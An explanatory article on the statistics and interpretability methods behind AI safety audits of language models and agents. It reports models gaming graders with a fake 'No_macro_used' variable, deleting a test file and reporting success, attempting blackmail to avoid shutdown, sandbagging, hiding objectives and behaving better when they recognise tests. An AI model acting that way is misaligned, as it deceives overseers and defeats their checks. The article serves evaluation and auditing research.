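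OpenAI gives its auditing agents a lot of computing power and lets them change a task or its environment, watch the model's response and adjust the next attempt. The agents are useful for finding failures that are rare or need unusual conditions, and OpenAI can check whether its safeguards would have caught each failure they provoke. But the number of failures they find is weak evidence of how often customers would encounter one. When OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude 4 models in 2025, it similarly warned that it had designed the tests to be difficult, so the results did not directly represent real-world misbehaviour.

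The claim about the coding agent concerns a rate, so the reviewers need tasks that resemble customers' work in roughly the right proportions. They choose a fixed set of 3,000 tasks and separately use auditing agents to look for conditions the set leaves out.

### What counts as one trial and as a failure

A count of clean trials only means something if the trials are roughly independent. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) explains that one trial is normally one task in a fixed test, but the whole campaign in adaptive probing. An expert who sends a hundred messages, writing each in response to the last reply, has run only one trial. A second trial requires another tester to start from the beginning without knowing what the first one found. Kaur thinks that counting messages instead of campaigns is the most likely way for evaluators to misuse the statistics of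 clean results in their own favour.

Some auditing agents can rewind a conversation and try a different continuation. A failure may then appear in a branch that the auditor abandoned, so testers need to decide beforehand whether to count such failures.

Anthropic's 2023 report on its Claude 2 model said that 4 of 328 test prompts produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, so they graded 1,640 responses, but the 4 refers to prompts. As Kaur points out, users receive responses, and nobody can recover the rate of harmful responses from the published figures. Kaur also looked at nine public reports on leading models and found only one harm rate with exact numbers of both failures and trials.

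The number of tests needed depends on what the scoring rule counts as a failure. If reviewers count only completed harm, an unsafe agent might fail once in 1,000 tasks. They could also count attempts that the sandbox blocked. If attempts are ten times as common as completed harm, in both unsafe and acceptable agents, about 300 tests would be as informative as 3,000 under the narrower rule. Kaur thinks a more sensitive scoring rule is the only way for a fixed test to detect a very rare harm. It helps only if unsafe agents still trigger the rule much more often than acceptable ones do. A rule that flagged every deletion would record many failures from both kinds of agent, so it would do little to distinguish them.

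Graders make mistakes too. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested whether Anthropic's models would sabotage safety research, using language models as graders and people to check their work. UK AISI reports in *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* that some models at first had sabotage rates above zero, but manual review traced all of these to errors by the grading model. In the coding agent's test of 3,000 tasks, a grader that wrongly flags 1 task in 1,000 would raise about three false alarms, as many as the real failures of an unsafe agent. People can correct false alarms by reading the flagged records, but to find failures the grader missed, they also have to read a sample of the records it passed.

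### How much a clean result is worth

Let q1 be the chance that one trial reveals harm if the system is unsafe, and q0 the chance that it does so if the system is acceptable. These are the detection rate and the false-alarm rate of a single trial. An unsafe system passes n independent trials with probability (1 − q1)^n and an acceptable one with probability (1 − q0)^n, so for a clean result:

likelihood ratio = [(1 − q1) / (1 − q0)]^n

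Kaur's paper is a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed. Its mathematics is elementary, as Kaur acknowledges, and a reader with a calculator can check all the results that matter here.

If the tests reveal harm as often as real work would, q1 is 0.001 and q0 is 0.0001 for the coding agent. An unsafe agent would pass all 3,000 tests about 5% of the time, and an acceptable agent about 74% of the time. The ratio of these probabilities is about 0.067, so a clean result would cut the odds that the agent is unsafe from 0.25 to about 0.017, a probability of less than 2%. An acceptable agent would still fail at least one test about a quarter of the time, so the reviewers should decide in advance how to respond to a single failure.

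Smaller tests give much weaker evidence. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model that produces harm on 1 prompt in 1,000 would pass it 59% of the time. Comparing that model with one that has half the rate, a clean result has a likelihood ratio of 0.77, which is very weak evidence for either.

Kaur calculates how many clean trials a developer needs at different harm rates. In each column, the unsafe system has the harm rate shown at the top, and the acceptable system has half that rate.

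| What the clean result should achieve | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds that the system is unsafe | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Keep the unsafe system's chance of passing below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cut the odds by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut the odds by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

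When the harm is ten times rarer, the developer needs ten times as many trials. The developer needs fewer when the two hypothesized rates are further apart. The coding agent's two rates differ by a factor of ten instead of two, so about 2,560 clean tests cut its odds tenfold, compared with 4,602 in the table.

Kaur concludes that fixed tests of a practical size are adequate for common harms but useless for very rare ones. If nobody can run more than 100,000 independent trials, no clean result can halve the odds for a harm rarer than about 1 in 70,000. The limit of 100,000 is Kaur's assumption, and a developer with enough computing power could exceed it, though writing that many genuinely different tasks may well be harder than running them. For harms this rare, Kaur recommends that developers look for other kinds of evidence instead of building larger test sets.

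Comparing two models takes more trials than judging one. Testers need about 3,700 prompts for each model to detect a fall in the harm rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200 80% of the time. With AdvBench, they would detect that fall only 23% of the time. If a developer reports that a new version did better than the old one on a few hundred prompts, the difference may be due to chance.

### The upper bound from zero failures

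A clean result also puts an upper limit on the failure rate, without requiring two hypotheses. The usual limit is the failure rate at which the system would have only a 5% chance of passing every trial. After n trials with no failures, this limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three, and Kaur traces it to a 1983 article by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand. For 520 prompts with no failures, the limit is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. For 2,100 prompts, the size of the largest of the eight test sets Kaur examined, it is 0.14%.

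A system with a failure rate above 0.57% would usually have failed at least once. This doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.57%, since that probability would depend on the prior.

For the coding agent, 3,000 clean tests give an upper limit on the rate of harm of almost exactly 1 in 1,000, but the claim is that the rate is no more than 1 in 10,000. Reaching that limit would take about 30,000 clean tests. The ratio of 0.067 looks more impressive partly because the example allows only two rates, so evidence against 1 in 1,000 automatically counts in favour of 1 in 10,000. An agent that caused harm once in 3,000 tasks would exceed the claimed rate by more than a factor of three, yet it would have a 37% chance of passing all 3,000 tests. The reviewers should report the limit next to the ratio so that the people deciding on the release can see this.

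### When one failure outweighs a clean result

For rare harms, one failure is stronger evidence than a clean result on the same number of prompts, as people tend to think. With 520 prompts again, and possible failure rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, a clean result has a ratio of 0.77 and exactly one failure has a ratio of 1.54, which is further from 1. As the harm gets rarer, the ratio for a clean result approaches 1, while the ratio for a single failure approaches 2 because the unsafe system's failure rate is twice as high.

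Kaur finds that for common harms, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure. With 520 prompts, the two are equally strong when the unsafe system fails at a rate of about 1 in 750. At a rate of 1 in 100, the clean result is 1.4 times as strong on a logarithmic scale.

At that rate the single failure also favours safety, which makes this last comparison easy to misread. An unsafe system that fails 1 time in 100 should fail about five times in 520 prompts, so one failure is fewer than expected. By Kaur's formula, a single failure favours safety only if the unsafe system's rate is above about 1 in 375. There is therefore only a narrow range of rates, between about 1 in 750 and 1 in 375, where a single failure counts against safety and a clean result outweighs it.

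The same thing happens with the coding agent as the number of tests grows. Below about 1,280 tests, one failure is stronger evidence that the agent is unsafe than a clean result would have been that it is acceptable. At 3,000 tests, an unsafe agent should fail three times on average and an acceptable one 0.3 times. One failure then has a ratio of 0.67, which slightly favours safety. Two failures have a ratio of 6.7, which would raise the probability that the agent is unsafe from 20% to about 63%.

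These calculations use only the number of failures. But a tester who can reproduce a failure has also shown that the agent is capable of it, a possibility that no clean result could have ruled out. So reviewers should read the record of even a single failure closely, including when the count alone would slightly reassure them.

### Checking that the test can find the flaw

The ratio of 0.067 holds only if q1, the rate at which an unsafe agent reveals itself, is 1 test in 1,000. If the tests are too easy or the graders miss failures, q1 is lower and a clean result is weaker evidence of safety. To measure q1, testers need to run the tests on a reference model with a planted flaw and count how often the flaw shows.

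Suppose the reviewers train a model to take a harmful unauthorised action in 1 ordinary task in 10, and their test flags such an action in only 1 task in 20, so it catches half of them. If it would also catch half of the coding agent's harmful actions, q1 falls to 1 in 2,000 and q0 to 1 in 20,000, and 3,000 clean tests give a ratio of 0.26 instead of 0.067. Because the planted flaw is common, a few hundred tests are enough to measure it, whereas a flaw that appeared once in 1,000 tasks would take many thousands.

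Kaur says that developers routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests catch them, and argues that nobody can weigh a clean result without that figure. This is a little too strong, since reviewers can often estimate a rough range for q1, but they would be guessing at a number they could have measured.

How often a test provokes harm from acceptable systems matters as much as how often it does so from unsafe ones. Kaur illustrates this with invented figures for adaptive campaigns. If a campaign provokes harm from 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones, a clean result is only 0.11 times as likely for an unsafe system as for an acceptable one. A fixed test would need about 4,400 clean prompts to reach the same ratio if unsafe systems produced the harm on 1 in 1,000 prompts and acceptable ones on 1 in 2,000. But if the campaign provokes harm from 85% of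 acceptable systems, even five clean campaigns give a ratio of only 0.13. Red teams usually report how often their attacks succeed, but readers can't tell these two cases apart from that figure alone.

q0 is harder to measure than q1, because it requires a system that the testers already know to be acceptable. Where they can't find one, Kaur suggests using the highest plausible value of q0, which makes the clean result look weaker than it may be.

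Testing a reference model with a planted flaw shows only whether the test catches that flaw. A flaw that arises by accident during training may appear in other situations or be less obvious. Testers can guard against this by planting several different kinds of flaws and by including older models that misbehaved without anyone intending it.

### When the tests are variants of one another

Teams that need 3,000 tasks usually write a smaller number of templates and vary the file names, the wording or the programming language. If the agent handles one variant safely, it will probably do the same with the others, so the later variants add less information than the first.

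Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants per template and ρ is the correlation between the results of variants from the same template. Dividing the number of tests by the design effect gives the effective sample size. Ten variants of one template therefore count as ten tests if ρ is 0, but as only one if ρ is 1.

Suppose the coding agent's 3,000 tests come from 300 templates with 10 variants each, and the correlation is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, so the tests count as about 1,579 independent tests. The ratio becomes (0.999 / 0.9999)^1,579, or 0.24. The odds that the agent is unsafe then fall from 0.25 to 0.06, a probability of about 6%. This is more than three times the probability if all 3,000 tests were independent, which would be below 2%.

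The figure of 0.24 is approximate. The design effect describes how clustering affects the spread of an average, and Kaur warns that putting the effective sample size into this formula is only a rough guide. A beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary between templates, is more rigorous. With the same correlation, it gives a ratio of about 0.15 for the coding agent, so the reviewers keep the more cautious 0.24.

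The reviewers also need an estimate of the correlation. A clean test run contains no failures, so they can't use it to tell whether failures cluster, although Kaur suggests estimating the correlation from the test run. They could instead estimate it from the reference model or from an earlier version of the agent that did fail. If they have neither, they should try several values and see how much the ratio changes. Writing 600 templates with 5 variants each would also help, since the same 3,000 tests would then count as about 2,140 independent ones.

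### From test tasks to real work

This arithmetic applies only to tasks like the ones in the test. Suppose the agent deletes data only in sessions longer than eight hours, and every test takes less than an hour. The agent will pass any number of these tests, and the results won't show how often customers lose data. Kaur argues formally that without some assumption linking the test tasks to real ones, a clean test places no upper limit on the rate of harm in use.

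Kaur also measured the gap for two well-known sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, by comparing their wording with 9,089 questions that real users had put to chatbots. On a scale where identical texts score 1, prompts within the test sets had an average similarity of about 0.18 to each other but only about 0.06 to the real questions. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because most users don't make harmful requests, so a set of harmful requests ought to differ from ordinary traffic. The useful comparison would be with real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them.

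In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used real conversations to forecast how often a new model would misbehave after release. They took users' conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. A grading model then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies. After the release, the researchers graded real traffic in the same way to check the forecasts. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

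For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted a rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual test of deliberately difficult prompts. Most predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones. The largest error was for a behaviour in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers blame most of their large errors on differences between the simulation and the live system, which they expect to reduce.

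For the latest model in the study, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming that nothing would change from the previous release. Many of the rates had hardly moved, which made that assumption hard to beat, but the result does mean that the method has so far proved useful mainly for detecting large changes. The method also can't find failures that don't appear in the sample, and Williams and colleagues note that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

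Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because their actions change files and databases. To avoid letting an untested agent act on a customer's live system, the researchers had another language model simulate the responses of the agent's tools. When this simulator had a copy of the original code, records of past tool responses and read-only access to some services, a second model could no longer distinguish real sessions from simulated ones. The coding agent's reviewers could use this method if the company has an earlier agent and some of its customers allow their data to be used this way.

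A clean result also shows less when testers ask a model what it would do instead of letting it act. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, criticise tests that describe a situation in a few sentences and ask for a choice. In one widely cited example, the model is a babysitter and can either keep the child safe or expose the child to something lethal. The correct choice is easy, and the testers have already told the model what matters.

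They argue that agents differ from models answering questionnaires in four ways. An agent reads long streams of messages and files, where the one relevant fact may appear in passing. It acts through many small steps, each of which may look harmless, instead of picking from a list. It reacts to the results of its actions, sometimes over many hours. And the software around it prompts it to plan and gives it a memory, which changes how the model reasons.

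Their strongest evidence comes from studies that compare the same model as a chatbot and as an agent. Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues found that models which refused harmful requests in a chat often carried them out when given tools. After other researchers gave a misaligned model standard safety training, it behaved well in chat tests but not when working as an agent. Some of the other evidence is less relevant. For instance, planning software greatly improves a model's success at number puzzles, but this shows a change in ability, not in willingness to do harm.

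Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept that the question is still open, and that a questionnaire may be valid for narrow risks in a product that only chats. For agents, they want anyone who relies on a questionnaire to show first that it identifies models with a known flaw. This seems fair. The reviewers of the coding agent could easily ask it whether it would delete a customer's data without permission, but they shouldn't count a "no" among their 3,000 trials.

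### When the model recognises the test

Even a realistic task can mislead if the model recognises it as a test and behaves differently. In UK AISI's sabotage tests, none of the models spontaneously sabotaged the research in any of 297 scenarios, but all of them could reliably tell the scenarios from records of real use when asked. UK AISI therefore says that it can't rule out that the models behaved well because they knew they were being tested. Also, if each scenario counted as an independent trial, a clean result across 297 of them would only put the rate of sabotage below about 1%.

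Williams and colleagues found a similar pattern at OpenAI. When asked to classify records, a model labelled between 98.9% and 100% of traditional test sessions as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. It seems to have relied largely on obvious clues, such as questions written like an exam. Sessions simulated from real conversations were much harder to identify, and the model labelled only 5.1% of them as tests.

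A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted. In 27% of sessions testing for scheming, the model's written reasoning mentioned that it was being tested. A model can also notice a test without changing its behaviour, so none of these percentages measures how far the results are wrong.

OpenAI found a case in which models behaved worse when they noticed a test, though one might expect them to behave better. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes the study, by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen. They compared models' results on a test of whether they respect warnings with their behavior in similar situations in real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. All six models did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points.

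The models' beliefs about the purpose of the test may explain this. OpenAI uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about how a task is graded or overseen, rather than about the task itself. When the models correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, they respected them 61% of the time. Some guessed instead that it was about prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model will read. A model that suspects an attack has a reason to ignore the warning, and the models respected it in only 23% of these attempts.

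Models that scored better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so a test like this can be useful for ranking models even though it gets their actual rates wrong. According to Infobae, the researchers caution that they matched tests to real cases only approximately and that six models are a small sample.

For a safety claim, the more worrying case is an unsafe model that behaves well when it notices a test. Suppose an unsafe coding agent recognises 90% of the tests and behaves in those as an acceptable agent would. Its chance of revealing harm in one test falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 5,300. The ratio for 3,000 clean tests then rises from 0.067 to 0.76, even if the tests are fully independent, so the result is very little evidence that the agent is safe. Running more tests of the same kind would be a very inefficient way to fix this. The reference model may not reveal the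 problem either. If it was trained to misbehave openly, it won't hide its flaw from testers, so its detection rate will overestimate the rate for an agent that does hide its flaw.

Developers aren't sure how often models recognise tests. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic thinks its models may do so more consistently than researchers believe, and that current ways of measuring this are imperfect. The problem seems to be growing. In the system card that thezvi quotes, OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. thezvi adds that the earlier model was already highly aware of tests, sometimes without mentioning it, so reading a model's written reasoning will miss some cases.

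The coding agent's reviewers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real repositories and sessions. They can then ask a separate model to pick out the tests from a mixture of tests and real work. If that model does no better than chance, the coding agent probably can't tell them apart either, unless it is more capable. The reviewers can also compare the agent's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in a small, closely monitored trial with real users, although rare harms will seldom appear in a trial of that size. If they have access to the agent's internal computations, they can take a more direct approach by suppressing its recognition of tests and seeing whether its behaviour changes.

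## Using interpretability to look for causes that tests miss

An unsafe agent that recognises tests and behaves well in them can produce the same results as an acceptable one. To tell the two apart, reviewers need evidence that doesn't come from the agent's outputs. Interpretability can provide some by revealing signs that the agent is being deceptive, has recognised a test without saying so, or is hiding an aim.

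Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it offered to a limited group of customers in April 2026, describes a training task that the model had to complete without using macros, Python or scripts. The model used macros anyway, and at the top of its script it defined a variable called No_macro_used, set it to True and never used it. The model wrote nothing about being graded, but a tool that describes internal activity in words produced phrases such as "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics". A careful reader of the script would have noticed the broken rule. The internal evidence shows that the variable was probably meant to fool the grader, which matters because a model that breaks rules and then tries to hide it may well do the same in other tasks.

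Internal evidence can also help distinguish a mistake from a knowing violation. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that a later model, Mythos 5, still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its internal activity indicated it was aware these actions were transgressive.

### What the methods compute

As a language model processes a text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. All the methods in this section start from these activations.

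The simplest method is a linear probe. Researchers record the activations at one layer while the model processes two kinds of examples, such as honest and dishonest statements. They then find a weight for each activation so that the weighted sum s tends to be high for dishonest examples and low for honest ones. The formula p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)) turns the sum into a probability. A real probe uses thousands of activations, but a toy example might have three, 2, −1 and 0.5, with weights of 1.5, 0.5 and −1 and an added constant of −1. Then s = 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 − 1 = 1, and the probability of dishonesty is 0.73.

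A high score from the probe means only that the model's internal activity resembles its activity on the dishonest examples, so the score's usefulness depends heavily on how researchers chose those examples. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, told models to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest character and followed this with true or false statements. A model playing a liar may differ internally from one misleading a user, so the score means little unless the probe also works on real deception.

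A probe finds only what its makers thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder doesn't need labelled examples. It is a separate, smaller network that rewrites a layer's activations x as a sum of patterns:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed pattern, which researchers call a feature, and each f measures how strongly that feature is present and is never negative. There may be tens of thousands of features. Training penalises the autoencoder for any difference between x and the sum, and also for the total of the f's. The second penalty pushes most of the f's to zero, so only a few features are active on any one token. To label a feature, researchers look at the texts in which it is strongest.

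Using a sparse autoencoder, researchers might find that a feature usually active in texts about rule breaking was also active when the agent deleted a file. The feature's label is a guess based on examples, and the autoencoder may not have learned the feature that matters. Still, features are useful for searching large numbers of records. According to *Section 4b*, an outside summary of part of the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic sampled training records and flagged those in which features for concepts such as deception were in the top 1% of their range.

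Other methods turn activations directly into words. The last step of a language model converts the final layer's activations into a score for every token it could write next. The logit lens applies this step to an earlier layer, but early layers often represent information in a different format, so the result can be gibberish. Gurnee and colleagues correct for this with the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They measure how small changes to the activations at one layer affect the final layer, both at the same token and at later ones, and average the effects over 1,000 texts to get a matrix J for each layer. Multiplying a layer's activations by J and then applying the model's usual last step produces a ranked list of words. The top words are those that the activations make the model more likely to write at some point, even if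 it never writes them in this text.

Researchers can also train a language model to take activations as input and describe them in sentences. Anthropic's version, the activation verbalizer, produced the phrase about obscuring intent. Sentences are easier to understand than lists of features, but *White-Box Interpretability*, another outside summary of the system card, notes that the verbalizer's descriptions may be made up. Anthropic therefore gives more weight to a concept when it appears in the descriptions of many tokens.

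Unlike these methods, which only read activations, steering changes them to test how the model's behaviour changes. Researchers average the activations over prompts that involve a concept, such as an agent realising that it is in a test, and subtract the average over similar prompts that don't. The difference is a direction, v. While the model runs, they replace its activations h with h + αv, where a positive α strengthens the concept and a negative one suppresses it.

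### From correlation to cause

Reading activations gives correlational evidence. In another case from the system card, Mythos Preview had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke a different test, so the model deleted that test's file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. On about 10% of the tokens, the verbalizer's descriptions referred to grading, including worry about a penalty for deleting tests. This suggests that the model represented a grader internally while it deleted the file. It doesn't show that the model deleted the file because of the grader, and Anthropic says it did not test whether this hidden awareness affected the outputs.

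Two methods meant to measure the same thing can also disagree. In this episode, the sparse autoencoder found a feature related to knowingly breaking rules but nothing about graders. Anthropic trusted the verbalizer and suspected that the autoencoder was too small. Anthropic also built a probe for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, but the probe's scores correlated only weakly with the verbalizer's results. The verbalizer did pass a basic check, since it found evaluation awareness in only about 0.3% of turns in records of ordinary use by Anthropic's staff. In automated audits, 7.6% of turns showed evaluation awareness in the model's own writing, the verbalizer's descriptions or both.

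Steering can provide causal evidence. On an early version of Mythos Preview, Anthropic suppressed directions representing three things, one at a time: recognition of a test, awareness of monitoring, and behaving differently when observed. It limited the steering strength to about a tenth of the typical size of the activations, because stronger steering made the outputs strange. Any change in behaviour might still have come only from disrupting the model, so as a control Anthropic also steered with directions unrelated to safety, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving.

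Suppressing evaluation awareness modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour. Cooperation with users who wanted to misuse the model rose most, followed by cooperation with harmful instructions from the business deploying it. Deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. The small rise in deception came from graders giving slightly higher scores, and no record scored more than 4 out of 10. Even with steering, the model misbehaved less than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, did without it.

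So recognising tests made Mythos Preview behave somewhat better, and its audit results were probably a little too favourable. The result is also mildly reassuring about deception, since a model that was deceptive whenever it believed nobody was testing it might have behaved much worse under steering. But the steering may not have been strong enough to make the model treat the tests as real. Anthropic acknowledges in its risk report on the model, *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), that there is no direct evidence that steering would reliably expose such misbehaviour. Anthropic also didn't use steering in its most realistic audits.

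Gurnee and colleagues found a larger effect in an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. In their test, an AI assistant reads emails showing that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. Before the model wrote anything, the Jacobian lens showed words such as "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". The researchers then removed the directions for 28 words and word fragments associated with artificial situations. The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%, and the number in which it attempted blackmail rose from 0 to 13 out of 180 (7%).

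By the rule of three, a clean result in 180 independent trials puts the blackmail rate below about 1.7%. After the intervention the rate was 7%, about four times that limit, so a reviewer who relied on the clean result could have badly underestimated how often the model would resort to blackmail if it believed the situation was real. However, the 180 attempts came from only six versions of the scenario, so they were far from independent. Removing words such as "experiment", which also have uses unrelated to tests, may have affected the model in other ways. In most attempts after the intervention, the model still refused to blackmail anyone, on ethical grounds.

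### Testing the methods on planted flaws

As with evaluations, researchers can measure how often an interpretability method detects flaws planted in reference models and how often it raises false alarms on sound ones. In an auditing game, people or agents investigate the models without knowing which flaws, if any, were planted.

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an early auditing game in 2025, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to believe that reward models, the programs developers often use to score a model's answers during training, had certain biases, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. The model learned to exploit these biases and to hide this aim from users. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found its hidden objective. The unsuccessful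 team could only exchange messages with the model, while the others could also examine its internals and search its training data.

This shows that giving auditors more access helps, but not how much of the success came from interpretability, because the training data also contained evidence of the objective. The game also included no sound models designed to look suspicious, so it provides little evidence of how often such teams would raise a false alarm.

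Gurnee and colleagues later applied the Jacobian lens to the same model. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among its top 25 words at the start of answers to all sorts of questions, including "What is 17 times 23?". They never appeared in a comparison model without the hidden objective, and the logit lens found neither word in the flawed model. But the researchers already knew which words to look for. An auditor who didn't know would have seen mostly ordinary words, such as "chat" and "assistant".

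They also tested a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. On 40 ordinary coding requests, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "secretly" as the model began its answer, even when there was no test to cheat on. On requests that didn't involve coding, it showed no such words. Interpretability therefore depends on the choice of inputs, just as testing does, and an audit that used only ordinary conversation would have missed this flaw.

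### An auditing game that the auditors lost

Taylor and colleagues, most of them at UK AISI, ran a harder game about sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming in tests. A model that sandbags could hide a dangerous ability. One team prepared five models for the auditors, a second team of three or four people:

- Cedar imitated a much weaker model on many kinds of tasks unless the prompt contained a password;
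- Oak underperformed only on hacking exercises;
- Baobab was sound, but overused double negatives;
- Maple was sound, but sometimes switched languages;
- Yew was a sound copy of a small model, padded to look larger.

The auditors spent 160 hours reading records, trying different prompts and using deception probes. They classified only Oak correctly. They flagged all three sound models and concluded that only Cedar was fit to deploy.

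The probes were right about Cedar. Its deception scores were clearly raised across many tasks, but the auditors gave them little weight because they weren't sure what the probes were detecting. They had some reason for doubt. Double negatives set off the probes on Baobab, as the other team had expected. On Oak, the auditors checked the probe by instructing the model to underperform, and rightly ignored the probe when the score didn't rise. If they had known how often the probes flagged flawed models and how often they flagged sound ones, they could have decided how much weight to give the result on Cedar.

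In a second phase, the auditors had another 80 hours and could also train the models. They trained a model on one correct solution to a task and measured whether it improved on similar tasks. Cedar improved a great deal, and the auditors now identified it. They also cleared Maple but changed their minds about Oak, so they finished with two correct answers out of five. Training on one solution sometimes improved sound models too, by as much as 10 percentage points on ordinary tests, so even this method could raise false alarms.

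After the game, Taylor and colleagues tried sparse autoencoders on the two sandbagging models and found active features related to errors, hedging and refusal. But in the non-sandbagging model that both were made from, the strongest feature during the tests was related to refusing unethical requests, even though that model hadn't refused anything, so auditors might well have flagged it too.

Taylor and colleagues say that ten models (including those in a practice game) and one team of auditors are too few to estimate a detection rate. Their sandbagging models may also be unusually hard to catch, because the model-makers trained them directly to underperform and they had no need to reason about it in writing, where somebody might have noticed. On the other hand, the rules didn't allow training the models to evade probes, which a malicious developer could do.

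### Whether the tools help an investigating agent

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI agent, which let them repeat the game thousands of times. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or faking solutions to impossible programming problems. They trained some models on conversations that showed the behaviour and others on documents that described it. They then trained every model not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method.

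The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It questioned each model, using one extra tool at a time, and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

Interpretability tools helped only with the models that were easiest to investigate, which had learned from documents and received the milder training against confession. The tools raised the average success rate for these models from 40.2% to 46.9%, but lowered it by about 3.5 to 4 percentage points for models that had received the stronger training. Steering models towards honesty reduced the overall success rate the most, to 22.3%, because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the agent followed these false leads.

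The best tools collected responses to many varied prompts written by another language model, and didn't use internal activity. One of them, which asked the model to continue pieces of plain text, succeeded in 58.0% of runs. This advantage came mainly from the models trained on documents, so it may partly reflect how the researchers planted the flaws. On the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

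A tool that works well by itself may therefore not help an agent, although a sparse autoencoder did help in one case. By conversation alone, the agent found in only 1 of 16 runs that some of the models were sceptical about AI regulation when discussing specific laws. With the autoencoder, it saw features about regulation and criticism of government, asked follow-up questions on those subjects and succeeded in 8 of 16 runs. But when the hidden behaviour was faking solutions to programming problems, the autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of competitive programming, and the agent didn't form the right hypothesis from this evidence and only asked general questions about puzzles and code. More capable agents may do better, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow.

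These success rates can't be converted into a likelihood ratio. All 56 models had a planted flaw, so false alarms couldn't be measured on sound models, and an agent that has to make ten guesses will always name something. The results are useful for comparing tools, but they don't show how reassured a reviewer should be when an agent finds nothing in a new model.

Anthropic has tested its own audits, which combine behavioural tests with interpretability, on deliberately misaligned models in four exercises. The audits succeeded in the first three but failed in the latest, because the model introduced bugs into code only after working through several sessions with the same memory file, and the audit didn't create that situation. One of the earlier exercises also included two sound models, and the auditors identified all three flawed models without flagging either sound one. This result is encouraging,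 but five models are too few to support a precise rate, and nobody had trained the three flawed ones to conceal their flaw.

### Can interpretability reliably find deception?

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, wrote in a personal capacity in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that current research is unlikely to produce highly reliable ways to judge the safety of superintelligent systems. Nanda gives three reasons: interpretability methods make errors, researchers have no ground truth to compare the results with, and it is very hard to prove that deception is absent.

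The evidence from current models supports all three. The autoencoder that showed no sign of a grader in Mythos Preview may have missed it. When the probe and the verbalizer gave conflicting results about evaluation awareness, Anthropic could not be certain which was right because it had no independent record of what the model had recognised. A search that finds no deception covers only the inputs, layers and concepts checked. Gurnee and colleagues accept that a well-practised misbehaviour might not appear in the Jacobian lens, just as people can do familiar things without thinking about them.

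An older essay, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, goes further and claims that anything one wants to do with interpretability is probably better done without it. Sheshadri and colleagues' results partly support this, since their best tools needed only the models' outputs. Cedar is a counterexample, because the auditors found nothing suspicious in its outputs despite a long search, while the probes correctly indicated deception.

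Another objection, raised by a commenter on Nanda's post, is that researchers may not be able to convince other people they have found a deceptive AI without evidence from its behaviour. This is a real problem, since Taylor and colleagues' auditors couldn't even convince themselves. Researchers can reduce it by using an internal finding to produce behaviour that anyone can read, as Gurnee and colleagues did with the blackmail attempts.

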